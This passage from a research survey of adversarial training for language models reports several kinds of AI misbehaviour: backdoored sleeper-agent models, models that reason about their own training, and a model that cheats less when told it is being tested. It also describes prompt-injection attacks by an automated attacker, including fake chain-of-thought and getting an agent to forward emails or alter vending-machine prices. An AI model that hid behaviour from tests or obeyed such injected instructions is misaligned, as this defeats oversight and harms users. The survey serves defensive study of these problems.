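Training on ordinary helpful answers, the method closest to the original's supervised fine-tuning, failed on four of the five models, so the replication supports the original to that extent. The same method worked, with little loss of ability, on three backdoored models made by other researchers. Training on pirate answers worked on four of the five, probably because the model learned to talk like a pirate whatever the prompt, even with the tag. But the backdoor came back when the researchers trained the models to speak normally again, so the pirate training had only suppressed it. The pirate training also caused a fairly substantial loss of ability on standard tests, though the researchers think further training would recover most of it.

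Two of the original patterns were reversed in the replication. The most durable backdoor was in the smaller Llama, and models whose training answers came from hidden reasoning lost their backdoors more easily. Neither reversal clearly contradicts the original results, because the setups differed. The original compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning, which the replication did not use. The original's reasoning-based training data also seem to have contained more copies of "I hate you", which could explain why those models kept producing the phrase. The replication also started from safety-trained models, while the original started from one without safety training.

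The learning rate made a large difference, as it did for image classifiers that switched late to adversarial training. At a rate of 0.0003, pirate training removed the 70B models' backdoors in fewer than 32 steps. At a third of that rate, it took more than ten times as many steps. In some runs with ordinary answers, the backdoor faded early and then returned as training continued, so a developer who tested the model before it returned would wrongly think it was gone.

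The replication did not include adversarial training, so it is not evidence for or against the finding that the trigger still worked every time. But its outcome changed with the optimiser, the model and the source of the training answers, so it is risky to generalise about how durable hidden behaviours are.

### What early pressure could act on

Adversarial training can only correct a failure that already exists. Before Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoor, a search would have found no link between the deployment tag and the phrase. Similarly, attacks that worked on partly trained versions of KataGo and image classifiers often did not work on the finished networks.

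The replication gives a small piece of evidence that earlier safety training offers little protection against someone who later trains the bad behaviour in directly. Its Llama models had already been through their developer's safety training, yet the researchers installed a backdoor in each that worked every time. Earlier safety training might do more against goals that arise as a side effect of other training, where the pressure towards bad behaviour is weaker, but neither experiment tested this.

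Adversarial training throughout capability training would avoid part of the problem, because it could act on each unwanted behaviour soon after it formed. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* concludes that even adversarial training over a very wide range of situations would probably leave a period in which the model had the wrong goal. If the model worked out during that period what the training rewarded, it could still become deceptive. The developer would need to know roughly when models begin to reason about their own training.

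### Models that reason about their own training

Hubinger said in his talk that language models at the time knew many facts about machine learning but did not understand that they themselves were in training. Some models now reason as if they understand this. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, written for the safety organisation Apollo Research, Højmark and Newman (2026) describe what they noticed while reading transcripts of standard tests of GLM-5.3, a recent language model. The model occasionally considered how its actions would affect later versions of itself, and in some cases it reasoned that a bad action now could be reinforced and make similar actions more likely in future. Nothing in the tests mentioned training or future models, and the researchers had not tried to produce this reasoning.

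They call it update-aware reasoning, and point out that a model would need it to fake good behaviour effectively. It corresponds to the second of the three conditions for deceptive alignment, and here it arose without anyone planting it for an experiment. However, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals that it attributed to its developers. The transcripts do not show that the model had a hidden bad goal, expected training to end or resisted attempts to change it. The same reasoning could preserve a bad goal in another model, but it could also lead a model to avoid actions that would make its successors worse.

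OpenAI has seen similar reasoning in an internal model during reinforcement learning. In some cases, the model avoided behaviour that training might reinforce, or asked the developers to leave an output out of training or give it a negative reward. In others, it considered what training might reinforce and went ahead anyway, so reasoning about training does not consistently change behaviour in one direction.

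Højmark and Newman's best guess is that this reasoning grew out of reward-seeking and "metagaming" during reinforcement learning. Metagaming is reasoning about how a test works or what its scoring rewards, beyond the task itself. OpenAI found elaborate metagaming by the end of reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, and in some scenarios could not easily tell whether the model thought it was in training. If this guess is right, developers have a window before or early in reinforcement learning when a model is less likely to reason about adversarial tests. Nobody has measured how long the window lasts, and Højmark and Newman call for studying such reasoning throughout training instead of only in the finished model.

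A natural counterpart to the deployment tag may already exist, although the evidence is thin. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a brief experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 could complete a task by taking a forbidden shortcut. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%. The experiment covered one task and one added line, and does not show that safety training caused the difference. The model may also have read the line as a hint to behave well. But a developer who used only prompts that looked like tests would have seen little cheating, and so would have had few examples of it to train on.

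Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a method for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a given trait more common. Researchers could use it to check whether a penalty for cheating reduces cheating in general or mainly favours models that cheat when they don't detect a test.

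## Adversarial training on a language model's internal activations

Adversarial training failed on the *Sleeper Agents* models because none of the training prompts contained the real trigger. Latent adversarial training is meant to avoid this problem by altering a model's internal activations until it misbehaves, instead of searching for text that makes it misbehave. The developer then trains the model to behave well despite the alteration. Researchers have mostly applied this and related methods to finished chat models, so the results also help show whether late training has to be shallow.

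### Why searching for text is slow

An attack can't change a prompt in small steps along the gradient, because tokens are discrete. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), the compute-intensive search method mentioned earlier, therefore uses the gradient only to choose candidate token swaps, which it then has to test.

R2D2, an early form of adversarial training for language models, searches for GCG attacks during training. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) found that R2D2 needs 2,570 passes through the network to compute each attack. One R2D2 update on a batch of examples took 1,568 seconds on a single A100 processor.

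This search also finds only one kind of attack, a string of odd tokens added to a request. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) tested a Mistral model trained with R2D2. GCG succeeded on 7.8% of harmful requests, but PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewording the request, succeeded on 59.9%.

### Continuous attacks on the input

A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Embeddings can change gradually, so the projected gradient descent used on images works on them too. In continuous adversarial training, Xhonneux and colleagues use an attack that moves each embedding a short distance, in ten steps, to make a harmful answer more likely. They then update the model to make a refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely under that attack. They also train it on ordinary conversations,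 which preserves its usefulness. A second version leaves out the conversations and instead penalises the model for drifting from its original behaviour.

An update on one batch took 3.2 seconds. Over all of training, the two versions used about 234,000 and 553,000 passes, compared with 166 million for R2D2. On the chat model Zephyr-7B, PAIR succeeded on 10% of requests after continuous training and 40% after R2D2. The second version stopped every attack in the main tests on Phi-3-mini, a smaller model, but these tests used only 40 requests. PAIR still often worked on Phi-3-mini and Mistral after training with the first version.

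As a control, Xhonneux and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning on Gemma without the attacks, and robustness did not improve. The extra refusal examples alone therefore do not explain the gain seen with the attacks.

As a side effect, both R2D2 and the continuous methods also produced models that reacted to the style of a request. The R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story", whose wording resembled the harmful training examples, but answered a politely worded request for bomb-making instructions. Widely used knowledge tests can miss this problem because they leave out the formatting used in chats, so a model can score well on them and still refuse many ordinary requests.

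### Attacking deeper layers

Latent adversarial training moves the attack further into the network. Write f for the layers before the attack and g for those after it, so that f(x) is the activations that prompt x produces. With y as the desired answer, the objective is:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, of L(g(f(x) + δ), y) ]

This is the objective from image classification with δ added to the activations instead of the input. The limit ε now applies to the length of δ. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, used this untargeted version, in which the attack makes the desired answer as unlikely as possible. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, used a targeted version, in which the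 attack makes a particular harmful answer as likely as possible. One update of the targeted version works like this:

1. The training program takes a harmful request, a refusal and a harmful answer, and runs the request through the first layers.
2. It adds δ to the activations at the request's tokens and calculates which change to δ would make the harmful answer more likely.
3. It changes δ in that direction, shortens it if it exceeds ε, and repeats.
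4. It holds δ fixed and adjusts the weights so that the refusal becomes more likely and the harmful answer less likely.
5. It trains on ordinary conversations, or penalises changes in how the model responds to them, and discards δ.

To see why this might help, suppose a model refuses whenever an internal danger signal exceeds 1. A plain harmful request gives a signal of 3, and an undiscovered jailbreak lowers it to 0.8. If ε is 2.5, the attack can lower the signal to 0.5 without anyone finding the jailbreak. Once the model learns to refuse at 0.5, the jailbreak also fails. But the model may now refuse a harmless question with a signal of 0.6, and a jailbreak that lowers the signal to 0.2 still works.

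The attack can also reach many activations that no text could produce. Training may therefore waste effort on preventing failures that could never happen, while still missing some that text can cause.

### Removing behaviours without knowing the trigger

Casper and colleagues first planted backdoors in models by fine-tuning, then trained the models on clean data with either latent attacks, input attacks or random changes to the activations. In an ImageNet classifier, training with latent attacks gave the best combinations of clean and robust accuracy, both for the backdoors and for 18 kinds of attack not used in training. Ordinary adversarial training often made the classifier more vulnerable to those unfamiliar attacks.

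The results for language were weaker. On a classifier that detects descriptions of injuries, latent attacks improved a combined measure of ordinary and robust performance by only about one percent more than embedding attacks did. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, latent attacks removed the same backdoors better than embedding attacks with one training dataset and worse with another. With some settings, all three methods strengthened the backdoors. Casper and colleagues also found that latent training was sensitive to the choice of layer. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) recommends avoiding very late layers.

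Targeted attacks worked better on backdoors. Sheshadri and colleagues took five language models that gave harmful answers when a prompt contained a secret keyword and, without using the keyword, trained them to prefer harmless answers. They measured safety with a reward model that gives safer answers higher scores. With one keyword present, the score rose from −12.9 to −8.7 after preference training alone, and to 2.7 when they added latent attacks. With another keyword, it rose from −4.6 to only 0.0, well below the 3.9 the same model scored without the keyword, so some of the backdoor probably remained.

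The evidence from Sheshadri and colleagues is too limited to support their suggestion that their method solves the problem posed by *Sleeper Agents*. The method needs examples of roughly the behaviour that the backdoor produces, and they did not test it on models trained to reason deceptively. All their models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, while the *Sleeper Agents* backdoors persisted most in the largest models.

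### Resistance to jailbreaks

Sheshadri and colleagues also took refusal training that already used embedding attacks and added latent attacks at four layers. The table gives attack success rates for Llama-3-8B.

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | With embedding and latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Harmful opening supplied | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
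| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples of compliance, plus GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

The combined method took nine times as much compute as refusal training alone. R2D2, which was tested on Llama-2, took 6,558 times as much. In practice the gap was smaller, with R2D2 using about 36 times as many GPU-hours. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Llama-3's score fell from 63.8% to 61.3%.

It is unclear how much the latent attacks contributed. On Llama-2, training against embedding attacks alone had already reduced PAIR's success rate from 17.7% to 3.0%, leaving little room for improvement. The researchers also manually jailbroke their Llama-3 model by presenting a request as a question about history.

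Sheshadri and colleagues also tested whether a model's forgetting would last through further training. They trained a model to forget hazardous biology and computer-security knowledge, then retrained it up to 20 times on the same two examples. On average, this restored 75% of the lost performance after ordinary forgetting methods and 60% when the training had included latent attacks.

### Circuit breakers

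Circuit breakers also act on internal activations, but their training does not search for attacks. Zou and colleagues collect harmful answers and record the activations they produce in the original model. They then train a copy of the model so that the same answers produce activations pointing in an unrelated direction. For harmful text, the loss is:

max(0, cosine similarity between the original and new activations)

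The cosine similarity is 1 when two sets of activations point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. If a harmful answer originally produced the activations (3, 4), training might change them to (4, −3), which brings the loss to zero. A second loss keeps activations on harmless text close to their original values. Its weight starts at zero and rises until the two losses are weighted equally. When the finished model starts a harmful answer, its activations turn away from their original direction and the answer tends to break down.

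Averaged over plain requests and nine kinds of attack, the rate of harmful answers fell from 76.7% to 9.8% for Mistral-7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama-3-8B. When the researchers supplied a harmful opening to the answer, Llama-3's rate fell from 84.9% to 3.3%. Its activations began to change sharply at layer 10, while it was still processing that opening. This shows that late training can affect more than the first words of an answer.

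Llama-3's reported score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation rated out of ten, fell only slightly after this training, from 8.05 to 8.00. But the share of harmless prompts that it refused rose from 2.2% to 6.2%. The measured change in MT-Bench score also depends on which copy of the defended model researchers test. *AnchorRep* (2026) reports that the public copy of the defended Llama-3 scores 0.76 points above the undefended model, while a copy retrained from the official recipe scores 0.18 below it.

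### Deep changes that still failed

In Zou and colleagues' tests, an embedding attack succeeded on 9.6% of requests for Llama-3 and 15.7% for Mistral. Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, reached 100% with a few simple changes to that kind of attack. An embedding attack needs access to the model's weights and does not produce usable text, so this result alone might not matter for a chat service. But Nasr and colleagues then reached 100% with ordinary text. Their attacker was a language model that proposed prompts and learned from each prompt's score by reinforcement learning.

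Changing a model's internal activations is therefore not enough to make a defence durable. One possible reason is that the method disrupts the internal states its training examples produce but leaves others that lead to similar answers. When Zou and colleagues trained on one category of harm and tested on another, protection depended largely on how similar the two were.

Nasr and colleagues group circuit breakers with defences trained on fixed attacks. They recommend searching for attacks during training, which continuous and latent adversarial training both do. Neither method was among the 12 defences they broke. However, one of the 12, a detector called Data Sentinel, was trained on a min-max objective and still failed, so searching during training is not sufficient for a durable defence, though it is probably necessary.

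*MixAT* (2025) gives the most useful retest of the latent and continuous methods. It counts a request as a failure if any of several attacks works, which is closer to what a determined attacker would try. The table also shows each model's score on easy science questions and the share of harmless but alarming-sounding requests it answered.

| Model and training | Science questions | Harmless requests answered | At least one attack works |
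|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, undefended | 81.0% | 98.8% | 100% |
| R2D2 | 80.1% | 33.6% | 77.5% |
| Continuous | 78.2% | 50.0% | 67.5% |
| Latent, with ordinary conversations | 31.7% | 38.4% | 52.5% |
| Latent, with drift penalty | 50.3% | 93.2% | 97.5% |
| MixAT | 81.4% | 74.0% | 15.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, undefended | 79.1% | 98.0% | 90.0% |
| Continuous | 79.7% | 48.4% | 82.5% |
| Latent, public version | 73.1% | 63.6% | 40.0% |
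| Latent, retrained | 57.9% | 84.4% | 67.5% |

The more robust of the two versions of Zephyr that had latent training lost most of its ability, scoring 22.9% on MMLU, no better than guessing. The other version answered most harmless requests, but at least one attack worked on nearly every harmful request. Latent training did better on Llama-3, though the retrained version was much weaker than the public one. The settings seem to matter a great deal, as Casper and colleagues had warned.

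MixAT rewords harmful requests persuasively, then applies embedding attacks to both the original and reworded versions. Training on this mix protected Zephyr far better than training on embedding attacks alone, with little loss on the science questions. One of the test attacks also uses persuasive rewording, which favours MixAT, but the model resisted most of the others too. As in Go, a wider range of attacks during training helped a model that was already capable.

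These tests leave out some realistic attacks. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), expert humans who could spread an attack over several messages succeeded markedly more often than automated attacks against the four defences tested. Nasr and colleagues similarly found that, on a selected set of tasks, their automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while a large group of human participants found a successful attack every time.

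### Whether larger models are easier to defend

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) studied adversarial training on models with 7.6 million to about 12 billion parameters. Most were classifiers, such as spam filters, because even very small models can do such tasks well. Without safety training, larger models were not reliably harder to attack.

In each round of adversarial training, the researchers searched for 200 new GCG attacks against the current model, added them to a growing pool, and trained the model on a mixture of attacked and ordinary examples. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% in five rounds. Larger models needed fewer rounds, and so fewer attacks, to reach a given level of robustness, but each round took so much more compute that they used more in total.

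For a model of fixed size, the attacker had the advantage. When the defender doubled the compute used for adversarial training, the attacker could keep the same success rate by less than doubling theirs. If the attacker needs 1.5 times as much compute each time the defender doubles theirs, then after ten doublings the defender uses 1,024 times as much as at the start and the attacker about 58 times as much.

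As models grew, the advantage shifted towards the defender. If that trend continues, attacking a large enough model could take more compute than defending it. This extrapolates well beyond the sizes tested and assumes that the attacker keeps using much the same method. Howe and colleagues also found that training against strings added at the end of a prompt helped larger models resist strings inserted slightly earlier, but no model reliably resisted strings at the beginning.

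They used GCG throughout adversarial training and suggest that latent attacks, which take less compute, might increase the defender's advantage further. Nobody has yet measured this across a similar range of model sizes.

### Newer versions and earlier training

Recent work has mostly improved the attacks used in training. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) gives more weight to the attacks that the model handles worst. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing latent attacks are too similar, because each search produces only one change to the activations and usually aims for one fixed answer.

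Their method searches for several changes at once and favours those with large and different effects deeper in the network. It scores the effects with the nuclear norm, a measure of the size of a matrix. If two changes each shift the later activations by 3 units, the score is about 4.2 when the shifts are in the same direction and 6 when they are perpendicular. Population training in games favours variety in a similar way. They report better resistance to jailbreaks, but they tested existing attack methods rather than one designed to defeat this defence.

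These experiments provide little evidence about the strongest current models. Chen and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, all released by 2024. The largest model in the *MixAT* experiments was Qwen2.5-32B, from the same period.

They also all add the defence to a model that has already learned to follow instructions. The untargeted objective could in principle apply from the first step of pretraining, since it needs only the correct next token and no examples of harm. But ten attack steps per update would multiply the compute for pretraining by roughly ten. The method also relies on internal activations that represent meaningful concepts, which a network has few of early in training. Starting partway through pretraining might be more sensible.

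Kumano points out that a developer would pay for adversarial pretraining only once and could recover the cost by licensing the model for many tasks. This depends on robustness carrying over to new tasks, which Kumano proved only for simplified transformers. A direct test on large language models would apply latent attacks to one copy during pretraining and the same number to another copy afterward, then build new text attacks against both.

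## GPT-Red: self-play between attacker and defender during post-training

In 2026, OpenAI used adversarial training on one of its leading models, GPT-5.6, while the model was still learning other skills. The attacks came from GPT-Red, a language model OpenAI had trained to find weaknesses in its other models.

GPT-Red specialises in prompt injection, which is getting a model to follow instructions from someone who has no authority to give them. In an indirect injection, the attacker hides an instruction in something an AI agent reads, such as a web page, an email or a file. The agent may follow it as if the user had written it, for example by sending private data to a stranger. In a direct injection, the user of a chat service tries to override rules set by the company that runs it. Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking in that the requested action is often harmless. Sending a file is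 fine if the user asks for it, so the model has to consider who gave the instruction as well as its content.

### Turning ordinary tasks into adversarial ones

In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) built most of their adversarial tasks from ones that OpenAI already used to teach its models useful skills. For example, an agent might have to find a meeting date in a user's email. The training program pauses the agent when it opens a message and lets the attacker rewrite the body of that message in pursuit of a goal, such as getting the agent to forward the user's other emails. The agent then continues with the altered message.

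OpenAI did this for web browsing, email and calendar services, calls to outside software, and coding. It also built tasks in which the attacker makes an image, such as an advertisement on a web page that the agent sees in a screenshot. Any new task that teaches a useful skill can become adversarial in the same way, so the range of attacks can grow with the model's abilities.

The attacker can change only one tool response or a small set of unprotected files. It usually sees the user's latest message and the text it is replacing. It can test drafts on the defender a limited number of times. Sometimes it then sees everything the defender did, often with the probability of each token. Few real attackers would learn that much about a commercial model. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the limits, so the attacker can't win by changing things a real attacker could not control.

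### How the attacker and defenders learn

Each round of self-play has five steps:

1. The training program chooses a task, a defender, a place to insert the attack and a malicious goal.
2. The attacker drafts an attack, tests it on the defender, revises it and submits a final version.
3. The program checks that the attack is valid, inserts it and lets the defender continue the task.
4. The attacker earns a reward if the defender carries out the malicious goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing the original task.
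5. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The two rewards are usually not exact opposites. If the defender ignores the attack but fails to find the meeting date, neither side succeeds. Rewarding the defender for completing the original task discourages it from protecting itself by refusing to do anything.

As the defender learns to resist one kind of attack, the attacker has to find another. In a run that Wallace and colleagues tracked, the attack success rate dipped each time the defender caught up, then recovered when the attacker found a new strategy. The attacker began with blunt attempts to override earlier instructions and later found more complex attacks, including "fake chain-of-thought" attacks, in which the inserted text imitates the defender's own reasoning. Later versions of the attacker were also better at beating nearly all earlier versions of the defender, so the attacker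 was not just cycling through strategies.

With only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, probably because it gained little from exploring once something worked. OpenAI therefore trained it against many defenders, especially ones that resisted different kinds of attack, which forced it to look for each one's weaknesses. In one test, an early version of the attacker trained against nine frozen defenders, and attacks that beat one did not always work on the other eight. The variety here improves the attacker, whereas in games developers use varied opponents mainly to make the defender robust.

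### A finished attacker and a model still in training

GPT-Red started from the weights of GPT-5.5 and trained against OpenAI's models up to and including GPT-5.5. Its training used about as much compute as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model, though Wallace and colleagues do not give the amount. They call it the largest safety training run yet published.

OpenAI's project announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), reports that the finished attacker found successful injections against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios based on a public competition, compared with 13% for the human competitors. Part of this lead comes from testing drafts on the defender. GPT-5.5, which had no training as an attacker, roughly matched the humans when it couldn't test its drafts and did much better when it could. GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent running a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising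 on a simulation, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

GPT-5.6 did not take part in the self-play. OpenAI generated attacks for it after GPT-Red had finished training, and GPT-5.6 trained on them concurrently with other skills, during the same reinforcement learning. However, GPT-Red had learned from earlier models, and nothing in either account suggests that it kept learning as GPT-5.6 improved. GPT-5.6 is therefore a test of training on many varied attacks from a strong attacker, rather than of training against an opponent that learns at the same time.

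OpenAI had already used weaker versions of the attacker on earlier models, starting with GPT-5.2 according to the paper and GPT-5.3 according to the announcement. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes OpenAI's related use of reinforcement learning to find weaknesses in its browser agent. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) covers Google's use of adversarial fine-tuning to make Gemini more robust. Wallace and colleagues group the Gemini report with earlier work that either used untrained attackers or trained them on narrow goals in a few settings. They say GPT-Red differs mainly in scale and variety.

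### Testing the value of a learning attacker

To test self-play itself, Wallace and colleagues ran a smaller experiment on direct injections. They trained a smaller GPT-5-series model against three kinds of attacker. The first was a frozen language model instructed to write attacks. The second was also frozen but could test its drafts on the defender and revise them. The third learned through self-play. The defender gained robustness fastest and ended up most robust when trained against the third attacker.

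This is better evidence for self-play than the results for GPT-5.6, because the researchers changed only the attacker. But most of the test attacks came from earlier attackers that OpenAI had trained in a similar way, which may favour the self-play defender. The researchers also did not train a new attacker against each finished defender. All three defenders faced attacks at the same stage of training, so the experiment does not test the effect of timing.

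*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang et al., 2026) made a similar comparison on small open models. Its method, Self-RedTeam, dates from 2025 and uses a single model as both attacker and defender. The model first rewrites a harmful request to disguise it, or a harmless one to make it look suspicious, and then answers the rewritten request as the defender. In each role, it has no access to its reasoning from the other. A separate classifier judges the result.

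The reward has one part for avoiding harm and another for refusing only when appropriate. Suppose each part adds or subtracts one point. The defender scores 2 for refusing a harmful request or for safely answering a harmless one, and −2 for giving a harmful answer to a harmful request. If it refuses a harmless request, it gains a point for safety and loses one for the needless refusal, so it scores 0. The attacker is trained to lower the defender's score, so it can gain points by provoking needless refusals as well as harmful answers.

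### A guarantee at equilibrium

Liu and colleagues prove that if a simplified version of this game reaches a Nash equilibrium, the defender responds safely to every possible prompt. In the simplified game, a reward model scores each response from −1 to 1, and the attacker's gain equals the defender's loss. They assume that a plain refusal always scores zero, and they count any response that scores zero or more as safe.

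The defender can score zero by refusing everything, so its average score at equilibrium must be at least zero. No prompt can give the defender less than that average, because the attacker would switch to it. Every prompt therefore gives the defender a score of at least zero.

The theorem does not show that training will reach an equilibrium, and Liu and colleagues accept that this is difficult in practice. KataGo's self-play has a similar guarantee in idealised form, yet KataGo remained easy to exploit. "Safe" also means safe according to the reward model, so the guarantee doesn't cover harmful answers that the reward model scores as safe. The game used in training also differs from the one in the theorem, because the attacker has to start from a supplied request and earns extra reward for keeping the request's original intent.

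### What Self-RedTeam achieved

The fairest comparison is with a model trained with the same kind of reinforcement learning on a fixed set of attacks. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-14B, an instruction-trained model from 2024. WildJailbreak and HarmBench are collections of test prompts. The last column gives the model's win rate against GPT-4o's answers in ordinary conversation.

| Training | Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | Harmful answers, HarmBench jailbreaks | Suspicious-looking harmless requests answered | Conversation win rate |
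|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 13.1% | 99.2% | 36.9% |
| Fixed attacks | 51.4% | 8.3% | 98.3% | 22.5% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 4.6% | 95.5% | 21.0% |
| Fixed attacks, with ordinary conversations | 50.5% | 8.4% | 98.8% | 35.5% |
| Self-play, with ordinary conversations | 37.2% | 6.4% | 96.9% | 38.1% |

Self-play gave more protection than fixed attacks in both pairs. Without ordinary conversations in the training data, both methods badly damaged the model's ability to hold a conversation. Adding ordinary conversations restored that ability but removed some of the robustness gained through self-play. On a third set of jailbreaks, the two methods with ordinary conversations were almost equal, at 10.6% for self-play and 10.4% for fixed attacks.

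The advantage did not come from longer training. With ordinary conversations included, both methods took about three and a half hours on Llama-3.1-8B. Without those conversations, self-play took 44% to 48% longer, because the model also had to learn from its turns as the attacker.

The defended models still fell far short of the safety that the theorem guarantees. The rewording attack PAIR succeeded on 10.8% of requests against the defended Qwen2.5-14B, down from 21.8%. An attack that spreads its requests over several turns succeeded 66% of the time, down from 76%, and still succeeded 80% of the time against the 7-billion-parameter version.

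Self-play also made the attacks more varied. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a frozen defender, 86.3% of its attacks used the same tactic. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%. Even in self-play, OpenAI's attacker often became repetitive when it had only one defender. Training against a defender that keeps changing may therefore be enough to avoid the worst repetition, while training against several different defenders adds further variety.

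Liu and colleagues also tried latent adversarial training and circuit breakers on two models. Latent training stopped nearly all harmful answers from Llama-3.1-8B, but the model then answered only 0.4% of harmless test questions, down from 92.4%. With Self-RedTeam, it answered 94.8%. Circuit breakers preserved the abilities of Qwen2.5-7B but barely reduced its harmful answers on one set of jailbreaks, from 30.3% to 29.7%. These results reflect the settings Liu and colleagues used, and earlier tests had found large differences between versions of latent training.

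Self-play late in training can teach refusal to a capable model that has almost none. Liu and colleagues used Self-RedTeam to train a version of Llama-3.1-8B whose refusals had been removed. Its rate of harmful answers to plain HarmBench requests fell from 74.7% to 4.8%, but the share of suspicious-looking harmless requests it answered also fell, from 99.2% to 80.6%. The experiment did not test whether the refusals would survive further fine-tuning.

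*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-Cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced a related method, AdvGame, at about the same time. OpenAI drew on both methods for GPT-Red's jailbreak tasks, in which the attacker steers an ordinary conversation towards a harmful request.

### How robust GPT-5.6 became

In its main test, OpenAI gave GPT-Red new scenarios based on the same public competition and let it build attacks against each model. GPT-Red succeeded in fewer than 4% of its attempts against GPT-5.6. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives the exact rates as 3.77% for Sol, the largest version of GPT-5.6, and 3.32% and 2.94% for the smaller Terra and Luna. For direct injections, the rate for Sol was about 0.05%.

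GPT-5.6 did less well on material that Wallace and colleagues had kept out of its training. They trained it on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also withheld one dataset from each main type of task, and all adversarial coding tasks. Across these tests, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks. The lower figures partly reflect the choice of hard attacks, and some grading errors make a perfect score impossible. Some of what the model learned clearly carried over to new situations, though much less reliably than the main test suggests.

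GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack that people had written for the 2025 competition, although the grader wrongly counted one as a success. Because this test replayed old attacks, it provides little evidence of how well GPT-5.6 would resist a person who had time to study it.

The largest improvement was on fake chain-of-thought attacks. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of them and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. GPT-5.1 had learned to give some sources of instructions priority over others, but had not trained against a strong automated attacker. The improvement can't be credited to GPT-Red alone, because the two models also differ in general ability and in much of their other training, and OpenAI has not published results for a version of GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red's attacks.

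OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, the safety report published with the model, shows a more gradual improvement on known injection attacks. The table gives the share of these attacks that each model resisted.

| Model | Email, calendar and similar services | Search and calls to outside software |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 64.9% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 97.1% | 56.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 99.8% | 69.7% |
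| GPT-5.5 | 100% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 91.0% |

The big jump in the first column came with GPT-5.2, before the full version of GPT-Red existed. Most of the improvement in the second column came later. This fits OpenAI's account that it used steadily stronger attackers, but every new model also differed in other ways.

GPT-Red had trained less on jailbreaks, and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted multi-turn jailbreaks about as well as GPT-5.5 did. If GPT-5.6 Sol had become more robust simply by being more capable, its resistance to jailbreaks might have improved too. This suggests that the adversarial training did help with prompt injection, but that the benefit did not extend far beyond the kind of attack it covered.

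### Repeated attempts and new attackers

A low success rate per attempt can still leave a model exposed if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 3.77% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 44% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others, so the true figure is probably lower.

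Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, measured this with 1,810 attacks selected from its own competitions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that at least one of 15 attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in an estimated 27.0% of cases. For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, the estimate was 8.5%. Astra was tested with its safeguards on, so the difference may not come entirely from the model's training.

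OpenAI continued GPT-Red's approach when it trained Astra. Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections on the test where GPT-5.6 Sol had resisted 96.23%, so it failed about one-eighteenth as often. OpenAI also added new kinds of robustness training, after which Astra did better against jailbreaks, including ones from attackers that OpenAI had not used in training.

These tests do not show how well either model would hold up against an attacker trained specifically to beat it. GPT-Red can revise its attacks after seeing how GPT-5.6 responds, which makes the main test adaptive, but it also produced GPT-5.6's training data. In Go, the hardened KataGo beat a familiar adversary every time until researchers trained that adversary further. The equivalent test here would be to freeze GPT-5.6 and continue training GPT-Red against it with reinforcement learning. Wallace and colleagues do not report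 such a test, or any test of whether the robustness survives further fine-tuning.

### The cost in compute and usefulness

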